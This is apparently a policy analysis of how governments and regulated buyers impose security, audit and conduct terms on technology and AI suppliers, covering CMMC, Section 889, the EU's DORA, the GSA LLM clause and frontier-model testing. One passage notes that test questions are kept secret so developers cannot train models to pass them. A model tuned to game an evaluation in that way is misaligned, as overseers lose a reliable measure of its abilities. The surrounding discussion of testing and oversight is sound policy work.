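For ordinary commercial software, the government tried a general self-attestation requirement and later dropped it. In 2020 officials discovered that hackers had entered federal agencies through a compromised update from the company SolarWinds. President Biden responded with an executive order in 2021, and the next year the budget office told agencies to use software only if its producer attested to following NIST's secure-development practices. The standard form did not appear until March 2024. In January 2025 Biden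 ordered the government's cybersecurity agency to check the attestations, but President Trump cancelled this in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what assurance to ask for, though agencies may still use the form.

The requirement lasted less than two years after the form appeared, and the government never began systematic checks. It is hard to say whether the requirement made any software safer. A software company that invested heavily in compliance got little lasting advantage over one that waited.

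A statute protects only the parts of a purchasing rule that it requires. FedRAMP has a statute behind it, while the software rule and the 2024 DNA framework rested on executive policy. CMMC also has a basis in statute. Congress ordered the department in the 2020 defence act to develop a framework for contractors' cybersecurity, but the department still had enough discretion to suspend the outside assessments. A legislature that wants independent checks therefore has to write them into the law.

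### Section 889 and the contractor's whole business

Unlike CMMC and FedRAMP, Section 889 of the 2019 defence act does not let a supplier limit compliance to its government work. Congress was worried about Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment, and named five manufacturers: Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The first part of the ban took effect in August 2019 and stops agencies from buying these manufacturers' covered equipment. The second part, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work.

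For example, a company that sells office chairs to the Army could lose its eligibility because it uses Huawei routers in a warehouse that serves only private customers. This makes Section 889 the main American precedent for an entity-wide condition. In the model, it removes the option of a split offering within the company, so the company must either replace the equipment everywhere or give up federal contracts.

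The ban has limits that matter for anyone hoping to copy it. It applies to the company that signs the contract but not automatically to its parent or sister companies, so a corporate group might be able to limit the ban's effect by putting its federal business in a separate subsidiary. Only the first of the ban's two parts flows down to subcontractors. The ban exempts some network connections, as well as equipment that cannot route users' data or make it visible, and officials can grant temporary waivers.

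Verification is light too. A bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has, then state whether it uses the banned equipment. No audit is required. This is self-attestation again, but simpler than CMMC's, because the bidder answers a clear factual question, such as whether a warehouse contains a Huawei router, rather than judging whether its security training is adequate.

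Section 889 also governs what a contractor uses, not whom it sells to. A rule that made AI suppliers check their other customers would resemble it in covering business unrelated to the government's purchase. But it would require much more work, because the checks would be ongoing, whereas a company can replace its routers once. Section 889 shows that Congress is willing to make eligibility depend on a contractor's private business. It is much weaker evidence that an agency could do the same without Congress, or that the approach would work for a duty that requires judgement.

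### Schoemaker's lessons for AI

Schoemaker, an Air Force officer, wrote his 2024 study of this record for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to work out how the government should enforce AI standards through its contracts. He recommends sorting AI systems by risk and auditing only the riskier ones. Outside auditors would help because the government has too few AI experts, but officials would make the final decision. He also wants contracts to require suppliers to report AI incidents.

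Experience since then mostly supports his caution about audits. CMMC had already cut its planned outside assessments by 65%, and still did not have enough assessors. Finding enough assessors might be easier for an AI scheme, because there are far fewer major compute and model API providers than defence suppliers. But the assessors would need different expertise that is also scarce, and AI standards change quickly. CMMC still uses a version of the NIST standard that NIST replaced in May 2024, and its training bodies told GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials after any change.

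The Pentagon's experience also supports Schoemaker's advice to train buyers in advance. The Pentagon made its security requirements for CUI mandatory in 2017 but did not set training rules for its own staff until 2020. GAO found the same problem years later. The CMMC office wanted 70% of the relevant staff, or about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the programme's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 people had finished it.

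Schoemaker is less convincing on how far purchasing rules spread. He argues that the government's buying power made its cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" around the world, and that companies often extend federal requirements to their commercial business. His evidence for the first claim is NIST's summary of public comments on its Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary for private companies and separate from the 110 requirements in defence contracts. Companies abroad may have adopted the framework because it was useful and free. The contract requirements did not reliably change the behaviour of the contractors they bound, which makes a large effect on other companies harder to believe.

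His proposal for AI audits also depends on what the government wants to check. He expects outside auditing to work for AI because an auditor could assess a single product, as FedRAMP assessors do, rather than a company's practices as a whole. That is reasonable for testing whether a model leaks an agency's data. But customer checks are a company practice, and an auditor would need to see how the supplier treats buyers with no connection to the government. CMMC is the closer comparison for those checks, even though its assessors only had to examine the part of a business that handled government information.

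## Bank supervision and the terms cloud providers accepted

The Pentagon can replace a machine shop that refuses its security terms much more easily than a bank can replace Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so a single bank has little hope of changing these cloud providers' standard contracts. But all three, which also rent processors to AI developers, now offer European financial firms special terms, including inspection rights, because supervisors required every firm to ask for much the same things.

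### Responsibility stays with the bank

When a bank outsources a task, financial supervisors still hold the bank responsible for it. If a cloud failure stops customers from making payments, the bank is accountable to its supervisor even if the cloud company caused the failure. The bank therefore needs rights over its supplier to meet its own legal duties.

The European Banking Authority set out what it expected of banks in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. The EU then passed stricter rules for technology suppliers in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which entered into force in January 2023 and has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, according to DORA's preamble. In September 2026 the Authority replaced its 2019 guidelines with new ones for suppliers of non-technology services, as Morrison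 Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains.

DORA covers insurers and investment firms as well as banks. Under Article 28, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, they remain "fully responsible" for compliance when they use outside suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). They may contract only with suppliers that meet "appropriate information security standards". This resembles the DNA rule, except that no public body lists qualifying suppliers, so each firm has to judge for itself. Before signing, the firm must also investigate the supplier and consider how hard it would be to replace.

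### The contract terms

DORA specifies what a contract with a technology supplier must contain. It requires more when the service supports a "critical or important function", such as processing payments.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and access | The supplier cooperates with the firm's supervisors | The firm, its chosen auditor and its supervisor may enter, inspect and copy key documents |
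| Incidents | The supplier helps at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance | The supplier reports anything that might seriously affect the service |
| Subcontractors | The contract states whether the supplier may subcontract critical work, and on what conditions | The supplier's general duty to report also covers serious problems at a subcontractor |
| Location | The supplier gives notice before moving the service or data to another country or region | No further term |
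| Testing | No specific term | The supplier takes part in simulated attacks on the firm |
| Exit | The firm can terminate the contract and recover its data | The supplier keeps the service running during a transition period |

The firm must be able to end the contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or shows weak security, or if the arrangement prevents the firm's supervisor from overseeing it effectively. If the supplier uses subcontractors, the firm must consider whether a long chain of them would make the service too hard to monitor.

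For critical services, the bank also needs a tested plan for moving its data and operations elsewhere. The plan protects the bank if the supplier fails, and it should also improve the bank's bargaining position, because a threat to leave is more believable when the bank has worked out where it would go. But moving can be expensive even with a plan, and a bank that has built its systems around one company's tools may still have little choice but to stay.

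### What the providers accepted

Legislators dictated these terms because, according to DORA's preamble, financial firms often struggled to negotiate contracts that met their regulatory requirements. Even when a contract included a right to audit, firms could have trouble using it. Cloud companies sold standard services to many kinds of customer and did not always adapt them for banks.

A legal requirement helps a bank negotiate with a supplier. The bank can be persuaded to give up an audit right that it merely wants, but it cannot sign the contract without one that the law requires. The supplier also knows that other banks will make the same demand, so refusing would put its business with the whole sector at risk.

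Providers responded with standard addenda, extra terms that they attach to financial customers' contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer them, and so do much smaller companies. For example, the *DORA Addendum* from BIT, a Dutch hosting company, defines which subcontractor changes count as material, including replacing a subcontractor or changing where one provides the service.

An addendum creates a split offering because the supplier can attach it to some contracts but not others. The cost of splitting (D in the earlier model) is therefore close to zero for the terms themselves. A supermarket that rents the same servers as a bank gets no right to inspect them, but it may still benefit if the bank's audit leads the provider to fix a weakness in them.

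The supplier also usually drafts the addendum. Under DORA, both sides must consider standard clauses written by public authorities, but using them is voluntary, according to a passage in the preamble reproduced by Hannes Snellman. The addendum may therefore cover every subject on the list in wording that favours the provider. These negotiations are mostly confidential, so it is hard to tell how often providers refused a bank's request for more.

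It is impractical for hundreds of banks to audit a cloud company's data centres separately. A technical standard under DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, lets firms use pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection. European banks and insurers had already formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group for this purpose, and it has audited Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Pooling saves both sides money and gives small banks access to expertise they could not afford alone.

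Under DORA, the audit right is "unrestricted", but the parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A bank might accept an independent auditor's report instead of examining a machine that also holds a competitor's data. The exception is sensible, but it makes the audit right weakest where other customers are involved, and a rule about customer checks would have to cover those same customers.

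Nobody has shown that the new terms made cloud services more reliable. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Nearly a third stemmed from dependence on outside suppliers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These figures explain why supervisors worry about suppliers, but 2025 was the first year of reporting under DORA, so there are no comparable earlier figures. Firms in different countries also reported inconsistently.

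### From a register of suppliers to direct oversight

Each financial firm must keep a register of all its technology service contracts and give it to its supervisor on request. Supervisors can combine the registers to find out how many banks depend on the same cloud company, which an individual bank may not know.

Relying on a particular cloud supplier can be reasonable for one bank but dangerous when most banks rely on the same one, and no contract between a single bank and a supplier can deal with that risk. DORA requires firms to weigh the risks of relying on one supplier, but legislators chose not to cap how much business a supplier could have. In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that a cyber incident at one major supplier could affect many banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

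DORA therefore lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* describes a two-step test. A supplier must first meet numerical thresholds. The authorities then consider how much damage a disruption could cause, how far firms depend on the same supplier or subcontractors, and how important the supported functions are.

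The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025, after using the registers to assess suppliers and hearing their objections, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The list has 19 companies. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* names 14 of them:

- Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP, which sell cloud services or business software.
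- Accenture, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services, which provide consulting and outsourced technology services.
- Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services and LSEG Data and Risk, which specialise in financial data or technology.
- Deutsche Telekom and Equinix, which run networks and data centres.

The network company Colt is also on the list, according to ICTTF's *DORA*.

Each company has a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, which can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. DORA allows daily fines of up to 1% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, to enforce demands for information, inspections and progress reports. The fines do not apply to recommendations, which a company may reject if it explains why.

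If a serious risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service, so direct oversight still depends on control over buyers. DORA reaches foreign suppliers the same way, by barring financial firms from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

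During 2025 the authorities set up the committees and methods needed for oversight, according to GRC Report's *EU Supervisors Spotlight Digital Risk & Cyber Resilience as Financial System Evolves*. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025) scheduled the first full oversight cycle for 2026. PwC Legal expected that cycle to include initial examinations and recommendations with follow-up. It is too early to tell whether any provider runs its services differently as a result.

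At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, and there is no timetable for adding them. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. They might prefer one overseer to many separate inquiries from banks, and designation could reassure financial customers.

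The case is good evidence that large cloud companies will accept terms from a regulated group of buyers when those terms protect the buyers themselves and are easy to limit to them. It is weaker evidence for relying on buyers alone. European supervisors had outsourcing guidelines for years before DORA, which strengthened the contract terms and also gave supervisors direct powers over the largest suppliers.

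### The payment card standard

The payment card industry has tried something similar without a government rule. In 2004 the major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, adopted a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. The networks impose it by contract on the banks that process card payments, and those banks impose it on merchants and payment processors. The standard is closer to a seller's condition than a purchasing rule, because the merchant is buying access to the card network, but it passes from one contract to the next much as a flow-down clause does.

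Card networks have more leverage over merchants than any bank has over a cloud company, since few shops can afford to stop taking cards. The networks can fine the processing bank, which can pass the fine on to the merchant or stop processing its payments. The largest merchants must be assessed every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Even so, many organisations have not fully complied. Verizon, which sells security assessments, found that 55.4% of the organisations it studied were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016. The share fell to 27.9% in 2019 and rose to 43.4% in 2020. These figures suggest that many companies pass a yearly assessment and then let some controls lapse. They do not show that most of the organisations had poor security, because missing one control counted as a failure. The organisations were also not a random sample.

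Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee safety either. The retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, and hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it later that year. Strong leverage and outside assessors can get companies to pass an assessment, but keeping them compliant between assessments is harder.

### When private buyers act together

Banks could in principle bypass the supervisor and agree among themselves to boycott any cloud company that failed their security standard. This would give them some of the same bargaining power, but it could break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both restrict agreements between competitors, which can include agreements about which suppliers to use.

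Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead, although the association presented its approval as a matter of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe work.

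Some joint arrangements are legal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. EU law can also permit an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if the restriction is necessary and does not eliminate competition. But the buyers with the most influence over a cloud company are also the most likely to have market power, so a more effective boycott carries more legal risk.

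Buyers can lower the risk by publishing objective criteria, letting any supplier apply, and leaving each member free to decide whether to buy. Pooled audits fit this approach if the banks share findings about security but not their prices or purchasing plans.

A binding purchasing rule largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each bank is obeying the law and needs no agreement with its competitors. Informal encouragement from officials protects banks much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

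## What governments now require when they buy AI

The US government is a large enough customer to set terms for AI suppliers without coordinating with other buyers. Since 19 October 2026, its most detailed terms have been in a General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause covering large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and many writing tools. The clause reaches well beyond GSA because other agencies can buy through GSA's contracts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA designed it for government-wide arrangements such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of standing contracts with commercial vendors.

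GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that GSA's contracting staff may use such a change immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date. They may also add it to existing contracts if the contractor gets something in return. The change lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into its regulation, so a later administration could drop the clause without Congress.

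### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published two drafts before the final text. The 6 March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. The 17 June draft covered only LLMs, and GSA invited comments on it until 3 August in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to the law firm Covington.

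| | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI, including AI that the contractor uses to do the work | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for embedded or incidental LLMs | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suppliers covered | Any outside firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | LLM developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Suppliers that handle government data |
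| Flow-down | None required, but the contractor answers for its suppliers | Required for all four roles | Required for covered suppliers that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM |
| Conflicting commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Open models | No exception to a ban on foreign AI | Risk-based screening for foreign control | Origin terms need not flow down for fully open models or open-source components |
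| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Proof of compliance | Existing commercial documents, on request | Flow-down terms or supplier attestations | Flow-down terms, supplier attestations and records of due diligence |

The March draft would have affected many companies that do not sell AI. A consultant who used a chatbot to write a report for an agency would have had to disclose the chatbot and answer for its developer's conduct. The draft would also have banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Industry objected to this ban partly because it extended to open-source data and research, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version exempts contractors' internal tools unless the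 contracting officer decides otherwise (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The June draft introduced a mandatory flow-down, which meant its requirements had to pass through the whole LLM supply chain, including firms with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers may not know who uses their models, let alone have contracts with them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also worried that the draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely took this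 approach in the final clause.

The result is more lenient towards open models, but not equally towards all of them. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a model is "fully open" if its code, training data and parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are all public. Contractors need not pass down the origin and foreign-control terms for these models. Open-weight models, for which only the parameters are public, get no such exception. The distinction makes sense if GSA is worried about hidden behaviour, since outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was built. But few leading developers publish their training data, so the exception may help few contractors.

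The change to the 72-hour notice makes it harder to enforce. A contractor can usually recognise a security incident, but deciding whether a supplier has committed a "material violation" of the clause takes legal judgement. The contractor also has a reason not to investigate, because the 72 hours start when it learns of a violation.

Proof of compliance still comes mostly from the companies themselves. The contractor collects attestations from its suppliers and keeps records of how it vetted them, but no outside body routinely assesses compliance. GSA may have had little choice about some of this, because its own regulation generally bars it from requiring contractors to sign certifications unless a statute allows it. The main risk for a company that lies is again liability under the False Claims Act.

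### A small firm and a standard API contract

Suppose a ten-person company sells an agency a tool that summarises benefits applications. The tool sends each application to a large developer's model through an API and returns the summary. The company pays the developer $50,000 a year under the same online terms as any other customer.

The final clause applies because the LLM is a material feature of the tool and the applications are government data. The developer has never dealt with the agency, but it counts as a subcontractor because it handles that data. The company therefore has to get the developer to accept the clause. Several of the company's own duties also depend on what the developer does.

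| What the company owes the agency | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Protection of government data | A promise to protect the data and limit its use |
| Notice of a material violation within 72 hours | A warning early enough to meet the deadline |
| Notice within seven days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance | News of changes to the model |
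| Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective | Suitable training, or controls that let the company configure the model |
| Government access for automated tests | Permission to run the tests through the API |
| Evidence of compliance | An attestation and supporting documents |

The data requirements are the most likely to conflict with an AI developer's standard terms. PubKGroup, a news service for contractors, summarises the June draft as banning the use of government data to train models or for commercial purposes. The March draft also required suppliers to keep the data separate from other customers' data, restrict human review of it and delete it when the contract ended. A supplier could not simply accept a developer's standard terms if they let the developer's staff read prompts to look for abuse.

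The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. But a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so the clause can't override the developer's terms with the company. If the developer refuses to sign, the company could be liable to the agency for a promise it has no power to keep.

The clause requires the company to use "best efforts" in vetting suppliers, but passing the clause down to them is mandatory. A careful record might persuade a contracting officer to be lenient, but the government can suspend use of the LLM at any time. If it terminates the order for cause, the company may also have to pay to remove the tool, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $200,000 order, that could be $50,000, as much as the company pays for a year's use of the model. If the company falsely claims to have passed the clause down, it risks liability under the False Claims Act.

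The company has three realistic alternatives to giving up the sale. It could buy access to the same model through a cloud platform that has accepted the clause, switch to a developer that will sign, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. With the last option, the clause's terms don't have to be passed down to the developer, because the developer never receives government data. The company still has to meet the terms on foreign control, which could rule out a Chinese model.

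Large AI developers will probably offer a standard government addendum to their contracts, perhaps at a higher price. They already want government business, and many contractors now need the same terms, much as European banks did under DORA. No developer will rewrite its contracts for a single contractor that spends $50,000 a year, but an addendum would give that contractor the terms it needs without changing them for the developer's private customers.

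### Origin and neutrality

GSA's March draft took the term "American AI systems", meaning systems developed and produced in the United States, from memorandum M-25-22, the White House budget office's guidance on buying AI. A companion memorandum on using AI requires agencies to prepare impact assessments, and the draft required contractors to supply the information for them. States have their own rules, such as California's purchasing order N-5-26, so a vendor that sells to both federal and state governments may have to follow more than one set.

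The neutrality requirement began with a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which told agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) summarises the principles as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The budget office issued guidance based on the order, and GSA's March draft made that guidance a contract term. Under the draft, a contractor that failed to follow the principles could have lost its contract and had to pay for removing the system.

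The final clause drops most of this language. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomes the change and says it reflects how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause still lets the government ask for documents tied to the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use this phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still pressure vendors, though with less room than under the earlier drafts.

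The Department of Energy has kept a stricter rule than GSA. Its clause on unbiased AI applies to subcontractors at every tier, whereas GSA's applies only to suppliers that handle government data. Under the department's acquisition letter, non-compliance may lead to termination. Compliance is also considered material, so a false statement about neutrality could more easily support a False Claims Act case. These consequences are harsh, given that even specialists dispute what the rule means.

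Neutrality terms are harder than data terms to confine to government customers. A developer can store an agency's documents separately at little cost, but training a separate model for agencies would be expensive. That would make D high in the earlier model, and the developer might change its AI model for everyone. But it can often give the government's version different standing instructions instead. The final GSA clause also requires little that a developer wouldn't want anyway, since most customers prefer accurate answers.

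### Voluntary testing of frontier models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, before their wider release. Tillipman explains that officials were to develop classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer also helps choose those partners, who are supposed to use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure.

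The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered. The order expressly rules out requiring a licence to develop or release models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, but the White House cut the period to 30 days after technology leaders objected.

The government was already testing models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its results while they put the order into effect.

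OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, even though it could not compel them to do anything. Tillipman thinks they hoped to influence the details and avoid a mandatory regime, but also notes that they want federal contracts. Developers had just seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic out of its supply chain over limits on how the military could use its models. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since backed the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

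### Three routes from voluntary testing to a condition of sale

Tillipman describes three ways in which voluntary testing could become something a developer must do to sell to the government.

Congress could pass a statute that limits what agencies may buy, as Section 508 does for accessible technology. This is the clearest and most durable route, but no statute supports the frontier-testing process.

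The executive branch could act alone. A president issues an order, the budget office turns it into guidance, and agencies write the guidance into their contracts. The neutrality rule took this path, from an executive order in July 2025 to a binding GSA clause in October 2026. GSA took two rounds of comments in between, which narrowed the rule considerably. One of Tillipman's suggestions seems to have influenced the final text. She proposed a test for when records of an agency's AI use reveal how it works, and the clause now contains a very similar definition.

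The third route requires no general rule. An agency can give credit to bidders whose models have been tested, or consider testing when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A prime contractor can ask its model supplier to take part in testing. Agencies have good reason to encourage testing, because most cannot judge a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves and none wants to have chosen the model that causes a major incident. CAISI agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for testing and adopting AI, so agencies already have a way to rely on central tests.

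This informal route would be the fastest and the hardest for outsiders to notice, because each agency could decide in its own solicitations, without a public draft or a vote. It would also be uneven, since a developer that one agency penalised for skipping the tests could still sell to another.

Tillipman's argument is a forecast, which she supports with FedRAMP and CMMC. But the suspension of CMMC's outside checks suggests that a voluntary framework does not always become a lasting mandate. Her case is strongest for the informal route, because even a small preference among agencies for tested models gives developers a reason to take part.

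### The objection to classified benchmarks

Tillipman mainly objects that the public cannot see the standard. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the NSA director can apply it even if the developer never asked for a decision. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right a developer could enforce in court. A company that lost a contract could challenge the solicitation or the agency's evaluation, but perhaps not the secret benchmark behind them.

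She accepts that the test questions should stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But she objects to hiding the standard itself and leaving no meaningful way to challenge a decision that affects contracts. She wants CAISI to publish the standard and testing methods, accredit outside assessors, and let them run secure tests in different places. The NSA would contribute classified information about threats in a confidential annex. Spreading out the work would also reduce the danger of giving one institution early access to every powerful model.

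Her proposal fits the lesson of the earlier cases that suppliers invest in compliance when they know what it requires. DNA companies can at least read the conditions for becoming an Adherent Supplier, and defence contractors can read the 110 requirements they must meet. A developer facing a secret threshold cannot work out what compliance would cost.

The objection to secrecy is weaker while the designation remains what Tillipman calls a risk label. Being covered does not mean a model has failed, and its developer can sell it without reaching a set score. Secrecy would matter much more if agencies began to buy or reject models because of the designation.

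A related national security memorandum, NSPM-11, already requires defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. The rule depends on a company's conduct over time rather than on whether one product meets a specification, so it is closer than the GSA clause to an entity-wide condition.

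### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its voluntary commitments include hiring outside auditors by a set deadline.

The Accord could become the basis for a purchasing rule by any of Tillipman's routes, though it is not one itself because it does not limit what any buyer may do. An agency could, for example, favour bidders whose auditors had found no serious problems. The Accord is unusual among these measures because its auditors may examine how a company runs itself, which a customer-verification rule would require. How useful the auditors are will depend on what they check and whether anyone outside the companies sees the results.

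### What the rules leave out

The federal measures mostly concern how suppliers protect government data, where an AI system comes from, whether its answers are neutral, and who gets to test it. The Accord adds outside audits.

| Measure | Main demands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Data protection, origin, accuracy and objectivity, access for testing | Contract term |
| Energy Department clause | Neutrality | Contract term at every tier |
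| Budget office memoranda | Origin, neutrality, information for impact assessments | Instructions to agencies |
| June 2026 order | Testing before wider release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Outside audits | Voluntary |

None of these measures is known to require a supplier to check who its other customers are. The June order comes closest, because it has developers and officials choose the trusted partners that receive a covered model early. They must decide who is safe to serve, but only for a few organisations and only before the model's wider release. After that, the order lets the developer sell to anyone it legally can.

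Government testing can benefit private customers in a way that data protection does not. If the government finds a dangerous ability before release and the developer fixes it, every later customer gets the safer model. The GSA clause helps them less, because its testing rights focus on the version government users receive, and a developer could fix a problem in that version alone.

The March draft would have prohibited an AI system from refusing the government's requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, making it harder for suppliers to enforce those policies on a government customer. The ban was part of the licence that contractors would have had to grant the government. GSA narrowed that licence in the June draft, according to PSC.

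## What a public buyer may demand, and the Anthropic dispute

US law gives the government much the same freedom as other buyers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business that can decide whom to deal with and on what terms. A private customer with enough bargaining power could ask an AI supplier to give up its usage policies, as GSA did in its March draft.

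If a government sets a contract condition that controls conduct with little connection to what it is buying, courts may treat the condition as regulation, which needs its own legal authority. This is a serious risk when a government requires suppliers to check their customers, because the checks concern sales to people other than the government.

### The president and federal contractors

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. President Carter used it to deny large federal contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and the government's own costs. The guidelines applied to a company's wages and prices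 generally, so the case gives some support to entity-wide conditions.

Two years later, another appeals court set a limit that matters for upstream suppliers. Liberty Mutual sold workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors. The Labor Department treated it as a subcontractor and told it to follow the affirmative-action rules for contractors. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the court ruled for the insurer because the link between its hiring practices and the cost of federal contracts was too remote.

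The most important recent test was President Biden's order of September 2021 that contractors have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19. It covered even employees who did no federal work if they shared a workplace with people who did. The government argued that vaccination would reduce absences and so make contractors more efficient. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept the mandate blocked for the states and groups that had sued, because they doubted that a law about efficient purchasing authorised a public-health measure on that scale. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). Biden revoked the order soon afterwards, so the court withdrew its decision and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

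According to the law firm Baker Botts, three appeals courts have applied the "major questions doctrine" to presidential purchasing orders. The doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic or political significance. The firm thought the most aggressive parts of GSA's March draft were vulnerable because they relied on the Procurement Act's general language.

Suppose a president ordered contractors to rent computing power only from providers that check all their customers. The government could argue that a provider that doesn't know its customers may be hosting hackers who will attack the machines that agencies use. That is a plausible nexus because it concerns the security of what the government buys. The government would have a much harder time arguing that stopping a stranger from training a dangerous model makes federal purchasing more efficient, even if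 it makes the public safer. The argument would be weaker still for a provider several contracts away from the government, as Liberty Mutual's case suggests.

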